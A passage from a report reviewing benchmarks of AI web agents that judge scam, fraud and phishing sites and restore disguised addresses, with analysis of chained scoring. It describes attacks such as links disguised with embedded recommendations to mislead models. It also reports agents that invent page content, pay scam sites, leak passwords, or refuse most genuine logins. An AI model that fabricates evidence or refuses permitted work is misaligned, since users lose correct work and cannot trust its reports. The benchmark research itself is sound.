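In this part, each model acts as a web agent, operating a browser one step at a time. It receives what the browser displays, picks an action such as clicking or scrolling, and receives the updated display. It has at most 30 actions and 600 seconds per site. It then reports whether the site is a violation or that there is too little evidence to tell. For a violation, it also names the type, such as gambling or fraud, and has to cite evidence from its own visit.

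The agent never receives the message, its own restoration or the site's original address, and each copy of a site runs under a random local name. A message promising easy winnings would suggest the verdict before the agent had looked at the site, and the benchmark deliberately allows harmless sites to have suspicious-sounding messages. A familiar address could let a model recall that a site is notorious, which would test its memory instead of its investigation. These restrictions make the results easier to interpret but the task less like real moderation, where a platform would also use the message, the address and any earlier complaints.

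Two of four trained annotators judged each site independently, and their verdicts matched on 82.5% of sites. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. Further review settled the disagreements and every site where an annotator had found too little evidence. The final labels, which serve as the correct answers, are 394 violating sites, 181 non-violating sites and 25 with too little evidence. When two annotators disagreed, at most one could match the final label. A typical annotator therefore matched it on at most about 91% of sites (82.5% plus half of the remaining 17.5%), which is a rough human benchmark for the models.

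### A program that always answers "violation"

Page accuracy is the share of the 600 sites that a model judges correctly, and a run without a verdict counts as wrong. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts. The last column of the table gives page accuracy for only the runs that reached a verdict.

| Model | Page accuracy | Macro-F1 | Failed in execution | No report | Correct, given a verdict |
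|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.8% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 1.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.3% | 51.2% | 20.7% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.2% | 48.8% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7% | 51.7% | 21.8% | 10.2% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 51.7% | 50.2% | 33.0% | 2.0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 51.4% | 4.5% | 36.7% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.5% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 1.3% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.5% | 51.0% | 47.2% | 1.0% | 80% |
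| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 29.5% | 38.0% | 57.7% | 6.0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 21.0% | 73% |
| Always "violation" | 65.7% | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

A program that labelled every site a violation, without opening any pages, would be right on 394 of the 600 sites. Its accuracy of 65.7% would be higher than that of any model tested, but it would not be useful because it would wrongly flag all 181 harmless sites.

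The program that always answers "violation" has a low macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for the three verdicts. For violations, its recall is 100% and its precision is 65.7%, so its F1 is 79.3%. Its F1 for each of the other two verdicts is zero because it never gives them, which brings its macro-F1 down to 26.4%. Every model scores higher than that. But a program that guessed at random in the same proportions as the labels would score about 33%, so Claude Sonnet 5's 36.5% is only slightly better than guessing.

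The baseline for page accuracy is therefore 65.7%, not the 33% that three possible answers might suggest. The mix of sites favours a model that readily calls sites violations, whether or not it can recognise a harmless one. Macro-F1 gives the 25 sites with too little evidence as much weight as the 394 violations, so a few more correct verdicts on those 25 could raise a model's score by several points. The two measures also rank the models differently, with Kimi K3 seventh by accuracy and second by macro-F1.

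### Runs that end without a verdict

Liu and colleagues classified each unsuccessful run by the first stage at which it failed. Across all ten models, 31.9% of runs failed in execution, for example because the agent ran out of actions or the system broke down. Another 8.2% produced no usable report, 12.3% reached the wrong verdict, and in 0.9% the agent recognised a violation but named the wrong type. The remaining 46.6% got both the verdict and the type right. So about 40% of runs ended without producing a judgement to assess, more than three times as many as ended in a wrong one.

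Low page accuracy may therefore have little to do with poor judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 had by far the fewest execution failures, at 4.5%, but it gave no report in 36.7% of runs. When it gave a verdict, it was right about 85% of the time. GPT-5.2 ranks second by accuracy mainly because it reached a verdict in 77.5% of runs, more than any other model except GPT-5.6 Sol, though only 74% of its verdicts were correct.

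The last column is not a fair ranking either, because Doubao Seed 2.0 reached a verdict on only 218 sites, which may have been the easy ones. The missing reports could have several causes, such as malformed answers or refusals to discuss the site, and each would need a different fix.

As with restored addresses, a missing verdict is usually less harmful than a wrong one, because the system can try again or pass the site to a person. Retrying might recover many of the lost runs, but each model visited each site only once, so it is unclear how many failures would happen again. Differences of a few points in accuracy mean little, because with 600 sites, the choice of sites alone makes an accuracy near 50% uncertain by about 4 points either way. That is more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.4.

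### False alarms on login and payment pages

Because two thirds of the sites in RiskChainBench are violations, a model that flags too much loses little accuracy. *FraudSMSWalker* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a more even mix and measured false alarms directly. Its dataset has 699 pairs of text messages and web pages, in Chinese and English, of which 332 are fraudulent and 367 legitimate. The messages are based on real ones, with a placeholder where the link was. Nine web agents received each message and visited the live page through a tool that hid its address.

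Many of the legitimate pages ask for a login, a payment or a verification code. Banks, couriers and government offices send people to such pages, so the request alone is not evidence of fraud. The agents had to judge whether the message and the page, taken together, were deceptive.

| Agent | Fraudulent cases flagged | Legitimate cases flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 84.0% | 79.0% | 50.9% |
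| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 89.8% | 86.9% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.1% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 79.2% | 80.4% | 47.9% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 69.2% | 71.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.3% | 87.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.4% | 70.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 79.0% | 42.1% |

Every agent flagged more than two thirds of the legitimate cases. Labelling every case legitimate would have been 52.5% accurate, which is better than any agent managed. High detection rates such as Kimi K2.6's 90.1% are therefore misleading on their own. Six of the nine agents flagged a larger share of legitimate cases than of fraudulent ones, so a warning from any of those six was not evidence of fraud.

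Zhou and colleagues found that the agents often treated an ordinary login form or payment box as proof of fraud. The agents also took failed page loads and redirects as bad signs, and sometimes made up page content. They missed some frauds because the live page had changed since the researchers collected it.

The researchers argue that enough evidence remained without the address. Two people checked 140 cases, agreed on 96% of them, and after discussion matched the benchmark's labels on 98%. But the two checkers also had private notes on each case, which the agents did not, so someone who saw only what the agents saw might do worse.

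A second experiment suggests that the false alarms depend heavily on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 Plus saved versions of the pages, reduced to the title, visible text and information about forms. With the addresses still hidden, the model flagged only 16.9% of the legitimate cases, but also only 29.8% of the fraudulent ones. When the researchers revealed the addresses, those rates rose to 73.8% and 75.9%, because the model treated unofficial-looking addresses as signs of fraud.

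The gap between the two rates was 5 points on live pages, 13 on saved pages without addresses and 2 on saved pages with them. The conditions mainly changed how often this model raised an alarm, and it was poor at telling fraud from legitimate business in all three.

Correct answers often had weak support too. Another model checked whether each conclusion followed from what the agent had observed, and human reviewers agreed with 91% of its decisions in a sample. GPT-5.5 did best, with adequate support for 32.2% of its conclusions. Qwen3.6 Plus classified 356 cases correctly but had adequate support in only 56 of them. Scoring only the final answer overstates how well the models judge pages, as it did in the moderation experiments, where a third of the correct labels followed a faulty reading.

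### When the page contains clear evidence

Newer models did far better in a test with clearer evidence. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Each scam site showed a visible sign of the fraud before the agent could pay or submit anything. For about half of these sites, the researchers had to add the sign themselves, based on how such frauds usually work.

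Six models visited the sites under two sets of instructions. In one, the researchers asked directly whether the site was legitimate or a scam. In the other, they gave the model an ordinary task to complete there, such as booking a rental. A model counted as deceived if it took the final step, for example by making the payment.

| Model | Scam sites identified when asked | Legitimate sites called scams | Deceived during a task |
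|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 100% | 9% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 6% | 35% |

The false alarm rates of 0% to 9% are far lower than the 70% to 87% in FraudSMSWalker. The newer models and the design of the test probably both helped. The sites worked reliably, and the scam sites always contained a sign of the fraud. Some kinds of fake reviews and trust seals appeared only on the scam sites, which could have made those sites easier to recognise. There were only 53 legitimate sites, so a rate of 9% means five mistakes.

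Wu and colleagues tested whether the models could also explain the fraud on 80 of the scam sites. The models nearly always pointed to some fake sign of trustworthiness, but they named the method of the fraud on only a third to a half of the sites. A model can reach a correct verdict from a general impression that a site is dubious, but that impression is less useful to a moderator who has to justify the decision.

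Recognising a scam when asked did not stop the agents from falling for one during a task. They identified 95% of the sites that had previously deceived them. When their task was to activate a plan on an investment site that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days, five of the six agents confirmed a $200 payment. In 45% of the cases where a site deceived an agent, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead.

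A short warning in the task that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 points in the three models tested with it. It also lowered completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. The drop in deception is much larger than the effect of the general warning in the Chinese moderation experiments, probably because the agents could already recognise most of these scams and only needed a reason to check.

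The results don't seem to depend on one language. Agents fell for English sites somewhat more often than for sites in other languages, but the English collection contained more investment scams. Wu and colleagues found no clear effect of language after accounting for the type of fraud.

### Judging a link without opening it

A web address, a page and a message contain different evidence. Suppose a text message says that a parcel is waiting, and the link leads to a page asking for a card number. The page alone could belong to any shop. With the message, it raises the question of why a courier would need payment for a delivery already paid for. The address may settle this by showing that the site doesn't belong to the courier. A test that supplies only one of these can't measure how well a model combines them.

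*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested links alone. An attacker who controls a domain can't change its registered name, but can put almost anything before or after it. An address can begin with "www.google.com" and still lead to an unrelated site, because the domain that decides the destination comes later. Kong and colleagues also wrote recommendations into the address, such as a phrase calling the site a popular food delivery service. They disguised links to known malicious sites in these ways, introduced each link to twelve models as a helpful page, and asked the models to assess the risk.

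The most cautious models accepted about a third of the links, and the least cautious accepted nearly all of them. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, were old by late 2026. The disguises were also designed to be unusually effective, so the results apply to a persistent attacker rather than to the average malicious link. When a group of disguises fooled a model less than 10% of the time, the researchers analysed the failures and revised the disguises against that same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, accepted essentially none of the original parcel-tracking links but about a third of the revised ones.

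The benchmark contains no legitimate links, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. URLGuard, a small model that Kong and colleagues trained on 280 links as a defence, cut acceptance by 81 percentage points on average, but for the same reason the experiment does not show how many legitimate links it would block.

Older models look much better on ordinary links. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave three models 10,000 addresses from a public collection, half of them phishing. The models classified 88% to 89% correctly without examples and 91% to 94% with six examples. GPT-4o classified 88% of these ordinary addresses correctly without examples, but it accepted about 38% of the malicious links in MalURLBench.

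When phishing addresses are rare, most warnings are wrong, as with the coded restaurant reviews. In one of Hasan and BusiReddyGari's samples, only 10 of 1,000 addresses were phishing, and the published averages imply that about one in eleven of GPT-4o's warnings was right.

### When only the address gives the fraud away

Hiding the address in ScamWorld raised deception by only 2 points. When agents detected a scam, only 3.2% of their explanations relied on the address alone. The text of those pages usually contained enough evidence. A copy of a bank's login page is harder to judge because its content can be identical to the original.

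*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 fictional services. The phishing versions differed from the genuine ones in ways such as a misspelled domain, lookalike characters in the address or a missing secure connection. When a user supplied the link and asked the agent to log in, the agents often failed to check who would receive the password. Seven models gave away account details in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing cases. They were good at completing genuine logins and left at most 13.7% undone.

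These rates include some cases where the site name was correct and only the secure connection was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 gave away details in 90.6% of those cases but in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain, so its overall rate of 31.2% overstates how often a false name deceived it.

The most useful defence was to supply evidence that the page lacked. Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents each service's official domain and told them to compare it with the link. Five of the seven models then disclosed less and completed more genuine logins. GPT-5-mini's disclosure rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate for genuine logins rose by 23.4 percentage points. Adding an instruction to be cautious to the user's request also reduced disclosure, but most agents then completed fewer genuine logins.

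In RiskChainBench, hiding the address therefore probably impairs agents' judgement more for some kinds of violation than for others. A gambling site has to look like one to attract customers, so an agent can recognise it from the page. But a fraudulent copy of a real company's site may be impossible to identify without the address, however carefully the agent explores it.

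## What do separate tests of messages and web pages miss?

To follow a disguised message to its website, a model has to restore the address and then judge the site. Separate tests give a success rate for each task, but not the share of cases in which a model succeeds at both. Suppose a model restores 80% of addresses and judges 80% of sites correctly. If success at one task makes success at the other neither more nor less likely, it succeeds at both in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8).

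If the two tasks don't fail independently, the share of cases where both succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Suppose each task fails in 20 of 100 cases. Both tasks succeed in 80 cases if they fail on the same 20, but in only 60 if they never fail on the same case, because the failures then affect 40 cases. For given success rates, it is therefore better for the failures to fall on the same cases.

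In general, let A mean that the model restores the address and J that it judges the site correctly. Then

P(A and J) = P(A) × P(J | A)

where P(J | A) is the share of sites that the model judges correctly among those whose address it restored. Someone who knows only the two separate success rates can still set limits:

P(A) + P(J) − 1 ≤ P(A and J) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(J)

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The limits are close together when the model is very good at one of the tasks. For example, if a model restores 95% of addresses, wrong addresses can't lower its score by more than 5 points, however the failures are distributed.

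The same multiplication applies to longer chains. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing language models' errors in industrial use, gives the example of ten items that are each right 90% of the time. If they are independent, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. It also warns that this assumption fails for language models, because a model that misreads an early requirement tends to make mistakes in everything that depends on it. That kind of dependence can arise only if later steps use an earlier step's result.

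### How RiskChainBench joins its two parts

RiskChainBench has six disguised versions of the message for each of its 600 websites. Before testing any model, Liu and colleagues chose one version per site for the chained score. The chosen version always combines several kinds of disguise, and the other five count only towards the restoration scores.

A model's verdict on a site stands if the first address it listed for the chosen version leads to that site. If the address is wrong or missing, the verdict counts as a failure. This gives

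chained accuracy = sites with both the right address and the right verdict ÷ 600

loss = page accuracy − chained accuracy

The calculation reuses the models' earlier verdicts, so no model visits a site again. A wrong address cancels a correct verdict but makes no difference if the model had already misjudged the site.

| Model | Page accuracy (rank) | Chained accuracy (rank) | Loss in points | Share of correct verdicts lost |
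|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.8% (1) | 60.8% (1) | 2.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7% (4) | 52.3% (2) | 1.3 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% (6) | 49.2% (3) | 0.7 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.3% (2) | 49.0% (4) | 8.3 | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.5% (7) | 44.5% (5) | 3.0 | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.2% (3) | 25.7% (6) | 29.5 | 53% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 51.7% (5) | 19.3% (7) | 32.3 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3% (10) | 19.2% (8) | 7.2 | 27% |
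| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 29.5% (9) | 18.2% (9) | 11.3 | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.5% (8) | 16.7% (10) | 24.8 | 60% |

Kimi K2.5 falls from third place to sixth, swapping places with Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K2.5 judged 331 sites correctly, 32 more than Opus 4.8, but 177 of its correct verdicts didn't count because of wrong or missing addresses. Opus 4.8 lost only four that way.

Some of the other rank changes mean little. Opus 4.8, for example, finished ahead of GPT-5.2 by one site, 295 to 294. The clearest result is the gap in chained accuracy between the five models above 44% and the five below 26%. Page accuracy alone doesn't show this gap, since Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus are in the top five on that measure but in the lower group on chained accuracy.

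The loss in points can make a weak model look robust. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 7.2 points, less than GPT-5.2, but it had few correct verdicts to lose. Wrong or missing addresses cancelled 27% of them, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2.

Chained accuracy also has the same weakness as page accuracy, because a program can score well by calling every site a violation. With GPT-5.4's restored addresses, that program would score about 62.5% (65.7% × 95.2%), slightly higher than any tested model.

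### Could two separate scores have predicted the losses?

If restoring the address and judging the site are independent, a model's accuracy on the two steps in sequence should roughly equal its address accuracy times its page accuracy.

| Model | Address accuracy | Page accuracy | Product | Chained accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 62.8% | 59.2% | 60.8% | +1.6 |
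| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 53.7% | 51.1% | 52.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 49.8% | 46.3% | 49.2% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 57.3% | 42.1% | 49.0% | +6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 47.5% | 40.2% | 44.5% | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.9% | 55.2% | 22.0% | 25.7% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 39.1% | 51.7% | 20.2% | 19.3% | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.2% | 26.3% | 19.0% | 19.2% | +0.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 62.9% | 29.5% | 18.5% | 18.2% | −0.4 |
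| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2% | 41.5% | 14.6% | 16.7% | +2.1 |

Multiplying each model's two separate scores ranks all ten models in the same order as their chained accuracy, and the products differ from the actual figures by 2.4 points on average. The separate scores were enough to predict that Kimi K2.5 would fall behind Opus 4.8 and that Qwen3.6 Plus would lose around 31 points.

The products predicted some of the smaller losses less well. By this estimate, GPT-5.2 should have lost about 15 points but lost 8.3, and Kimi K3 should have lost about 7 but lost 3.0. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap for GPT-5.2. At its average address accuracy, it would have kept about 252 of its 344 correct verdicts, but it kept 294.

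One possible reason for the gap is that the sites GPT-5.2 judged correctly were also the ones whose addresses it restored. This would explain the whole gap only if the model judged about 67% of sites correctly when it had restored the address and 31% when it had not. That is hard to believe, because the agent never received the message or the restored address. Liu and colleagues also chose the tone of each message separately from the risk of its site, and the invented addresses contain no information about the sites.

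A more likely reason is that the two columns measure slightly different things: address accuracy averages all six versions of each message, while the chained score uses only one. If the tasks are independent, GPT-5.2 restored about 85% of the addresses in the chosen versions, compared with 73.4% over all six. Addresses may be easier to restore in the chosen versions, even though these combine several disguises, because some of the other versions concentrate on the address itself, by inserting easily confused characters or writing it vertically. Checking this would require the address accuracy for the chosen versions alone, but the main results give only the average over all six.

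The chained score adds little beyond the two separate scores, partly because the design prevents anything in the message from influencing the verdict on the site. The more valuable feature of RiskChainBench is that it provides both separate scores for the same ten models.

Most other benchmarks can't provide the two numbers. Wang and colleagues' moderation test has no web addresses to restore, and only one of its 12 models, Qwen3.6 Plus, is also in RiskChainBench. When whole messages were disguised and the instructions were ordinary, it kept 88.2% of its correct decisions on decomposed text and 76.9% on text with lookalike characters from other scripts, ranking third both times. Qwen3.6 Plus had the largest loss of any model in the chained test, though someone choosing a model by the moderation results might well pick it.

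These results are compatible because a model can label a message correctly without getting every character right, and the two benchmarks use different disguises. Consulting Zhou and colleagues' fraud test, where Qwen3.6 Plus had the highest accuracy, would not have helped because that test hides the address.

### The weak stage differs from model to model

The loss is also the number of points a model would gain from perfect restoration if nothing else changed. GPT-5.6 Sol would gain 2.0 points and Qwen3.6 Plus 32.3. Perfect judgement of the sites would add about 33 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20 for Qwen3.6 Plus. These last two figures are address accuracy minus chained accuracy, and they are approximate because they use the average over six versions.

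By this comparison, the weaker stage is restoration for Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus, and work on websites for the other seven models. The gap is largest for Claude Sonnet 5, which would gain 7 points from perfect restoration and about 53 from perfect results on the sites.

Many website runs ended without a usable verdict, so better judgement may not fix the poor results. Getting Opus 4.8 to produce the missing reports could raise its chained accuracy far more than correcting the few addresses it gets wrong.

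A simpler option for the three models that are weaker at restoration is to have another model restore the address before they visit the site. If GPT-5.4 restored the addresses and Kimi K2.5 judged the sites, the product would be 52.5%, about twice Kimi K2.5's own chained accuracy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same change would raise the product only from 59.2% to 59.8%, which hardly justifies running a second model.

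A platform may also receive several disguised copies of the same advertisement. Comparing them could recover part of the 32-point loss without a better model, provided that the system can recognise which messages belong together. Qwen3.6 Plus restored 39.1% of addresses, so if its errors were independent, it would restore the address from at least one of six copies 95% of the time. The errors surely aren't independent, because the copies share an address that may be hard to restore in any form.

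### What happens after a wrong address

In a working system, the outcome after a wrong address matters too. The share of cases that end with the right verdict on the intended site is

P(A) × P(J | A) + P(not A) × R

where R is the share of wrong or missing addresses from which the system recovers, for example by trying another address. Liu and colleagues' chained score sets R to zero. It also takes P(J | A) from visits on which the agent had no message to consider. It therefore measures how many correct verdicts a model loses through bad addresses, but not how a mistake in reading a message affects the judgement that follows.

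On the internet, a wrong character in an address can lead to somebody else's site, a risk the benchmark's scoring doesn't reproduce. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported on a study of "parked" domains, which are mostly expired or unused names and common misspellings of popular ones. The study found that the vast majority now send visitors on to scams and malware. In one case from October 2025, a misspelling of the address for the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center showed one visitor a harmless placeholder page but took a mobile user straight to deceptive content.

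A moderation system that opens the wrong site could clear the sender because that site looks harmless. It could also find a scam there and report a violation, but for the wrong site. A test that checked only the final verdict would count this second error as a success whenever the intended site was also a violation, as most are in RiskChainBench. The chained score avoids this by requiring the right address.

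An investigator who finds nothing at the first address would normally try the next, so second guesses could make R greater than zero. The chained score doesn't count second guesses. If they were right for half the sites that Qwen3.6 Plus lost, trying them would raise its chained accuracy by about 16 points.

But agents may be poor at finding another route on their own. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in the same study that measured how often agents gave away passwords. They gave agents an inbox with a phishing message about a real task, such as a bill that did need attention. The service's genuine address was in either the stored account details or an earlier email. An agent succeeded if it ignored the phishing link and logged in at the genuine address without giving anything away.

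The seven models succeeded in 0% to 27.7% of 672 such cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never disclosed anything to the phishing site, but it never completed the login either. GPT-5-mini did best, succeeding in 38.1% of cases when the account details contained the full login address and 17.3% when it had to take the domain from an earlier email. These results suggest that avoiding a bad address and finding a good one are separate skills. They don't estimate R for a moderation system, because the agents were potential victims with an account to protect, not moderators with a list of candidate addresses.

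### How the message can change the judgement of a site

The agents in RiskChainBench judge each site without seeing its message, so the chained score doesn't measure how a message can help or bias their judgement.

Ahmed and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on how it reaches a page. When a user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, Opus 4.8 gave away account details in 31.2% of phishing cases and failed to complete 6.6% of genuine logins. In another part of the study, the researchers asked it only to sort an inbox, and the link arrived in one of the emails. In that setting, it gave away details in 1.8% of phishing cases but failed to complete 88.3% of genuine logins. All seven models disclosed less and completed fewer genuine logins in the inbox setting.

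Some of that caution was reasonable, because nobody had asked the agents to log in to anything. The two settings also differed in other ways, such as how many accounts the agent could access. Still, a single score for how safely a model handles phishing pages would have hidden the difference.

RiskChainBench's chained score checks only the address in the restored message, but mistakes elsewhere could matter as well. These messages often contain access codes or instructions, and some sites reveal their real content only to visitors who use them. Even when the address is right, a wrong digit in an access code could keep an agent out of the part of the site it needs to inspect.

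The agents also receive some help that a real investigator would not have. For each site, the benchmark lists general kinds of interaction to try, without naming buttons or giving clues to the verdict.

### Reaching the page is a separate step

A correct address is useful only if the site opens. RiskChainBench uses offline copies of sites, which every model can open, but fraudulent sites often try to block automated visitors. *TraceScope* (2026), which describes a system for investigating suspicious links, reports a test on 71 live addresses, 46 of them phishing. A standard automated browser got errors or timeouts from 18 of the 71 (25%), although the sites were online. Another 40 addresses were already dead when the system tried them.

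The problem can be larger for phishing sites alone. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined 6,020 phishing addresses that Japan's national computer emergency team published between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated analysis services could not directly retrieve the phishing page for 77.0% of them. Some sites showed scanners a different page or redirected them, and others blocked them or were inaccessible. The figure probably overstates how often a prompt investigation would fail, because phishing sites are short-lived and some may already have closed.

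Chained accuracy also depends on whether the agent can reach the page. If a quarter of the sites in RiskChainBench had refused automated visitors, and these refusals were unrelated to the models' other mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol's chained accuracy would fall from 60.8% to about 46%. A site that shows scanners a harmless page is worse than one that returns an error, because the agent may confidently report that nothing is wrong.

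### A live test of the whole chain

To measure how one stage affects the next, researchers need to change what passes between them and keep everything else the same. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with maths problems in *The Decomposition Tax*. They split each problem into stages and had the same model carry out each stage in a separate call. In one version, each stage received only the previous stage's output, and in the other it also received the original problem.

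The largest difference in their main comparisons was for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on a four-stage pipeline. It solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages had only the previous output, 55.5% when they also had the original, and 79.5% in a single call. The researchers used another set of problems to test whether the longer input alone could explain such gains. They added a copy of each problem, blanked out to leave at most one word, and accuracy did not improve for any of the three models tested.

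Bu and colleagues also found that when one stage condensed the problem and dropped some of its content, giving the original again to the next stage helped more than giving it to the stage before, for all seven models in that comparison. Giving the original again might also help with disguised messages. The restore-then-classify pipeline that ReCAST outperformed, for example, gave its classifier only the restored text. But Bu and colleagues measured the effect mainly on maths, and it was smaller in the one other task they could measure cleanly, so it may be much weaker in moderation.

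A live version of RiskChainBench could use the same approach. Each model would first restore the messages, and the researchers would save its answers. It would then visit the same sites under five conditions:

| Condition | Message given to the agent | Site where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Page only | None | The right site |
| Plain message | The original before disguise | The right site |
| Restored message | The model's own restoration | The right site |
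| Full chain | The model's own restoration | Wherever its first address leads |
| Full chain with source | Its restoration and the disguised message | Wherever its first address leads |

The plain-message and restored-message conditions should use a placeholder instead of the address, so that an error in restoring the address isn't mistaken for a sign of fraud.

Comparing "page only" with "plain message" would measure how much the message helps or biases the agent. Any difference between "plain message" and "restored message" would come from restoration errors outside the address. The full chain would add the effect of wrong addresses. Also giving the agent the disguised message would show whether it can notice that it has reached the wrong site, reread the address and correct it. In both full-chain conditions, the agent should be free to try its other candidate addresses.

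Inside the closed test network, the researchers could make some wrong addresses fail and send others to a placeholder page or an unrelated site, either harmless or fraudulent. The proportions would come from a survey of real near-miss names. Some of the intended sites should also show automated visitors a harmless page. The test would be safe because no agent would leave the network.

Every site should appear with both a suspicious message and an ordinary one, and about half the sites should be harmless. Otherwise an agent that distrusts everything would again score well. The results should record which site the agent judged as well as its verdict. They should also count separately the cases in which it cleared a violating sender or accused an unrelated site, because chained accuracy treats these mistakes the same as giving no answer.

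Each site would need repeated visits, because many runs in RiskChainBench failed for technical reasons, and such failures could hide a small effect. Ahmed and colleagues ran their main comparison three times. Three visits to 600 sites under five conditions would mean 9,000 runs per model, compared with 600 now. Testing fewer sites would reduce the number of runs but could miss moderate effects. If the verdicts on a fifth of the sites were right under only one of two conditions, a five-point difference in accuracy between the conditions would be fairly clear with 600 sites but could easily be chance with 150.
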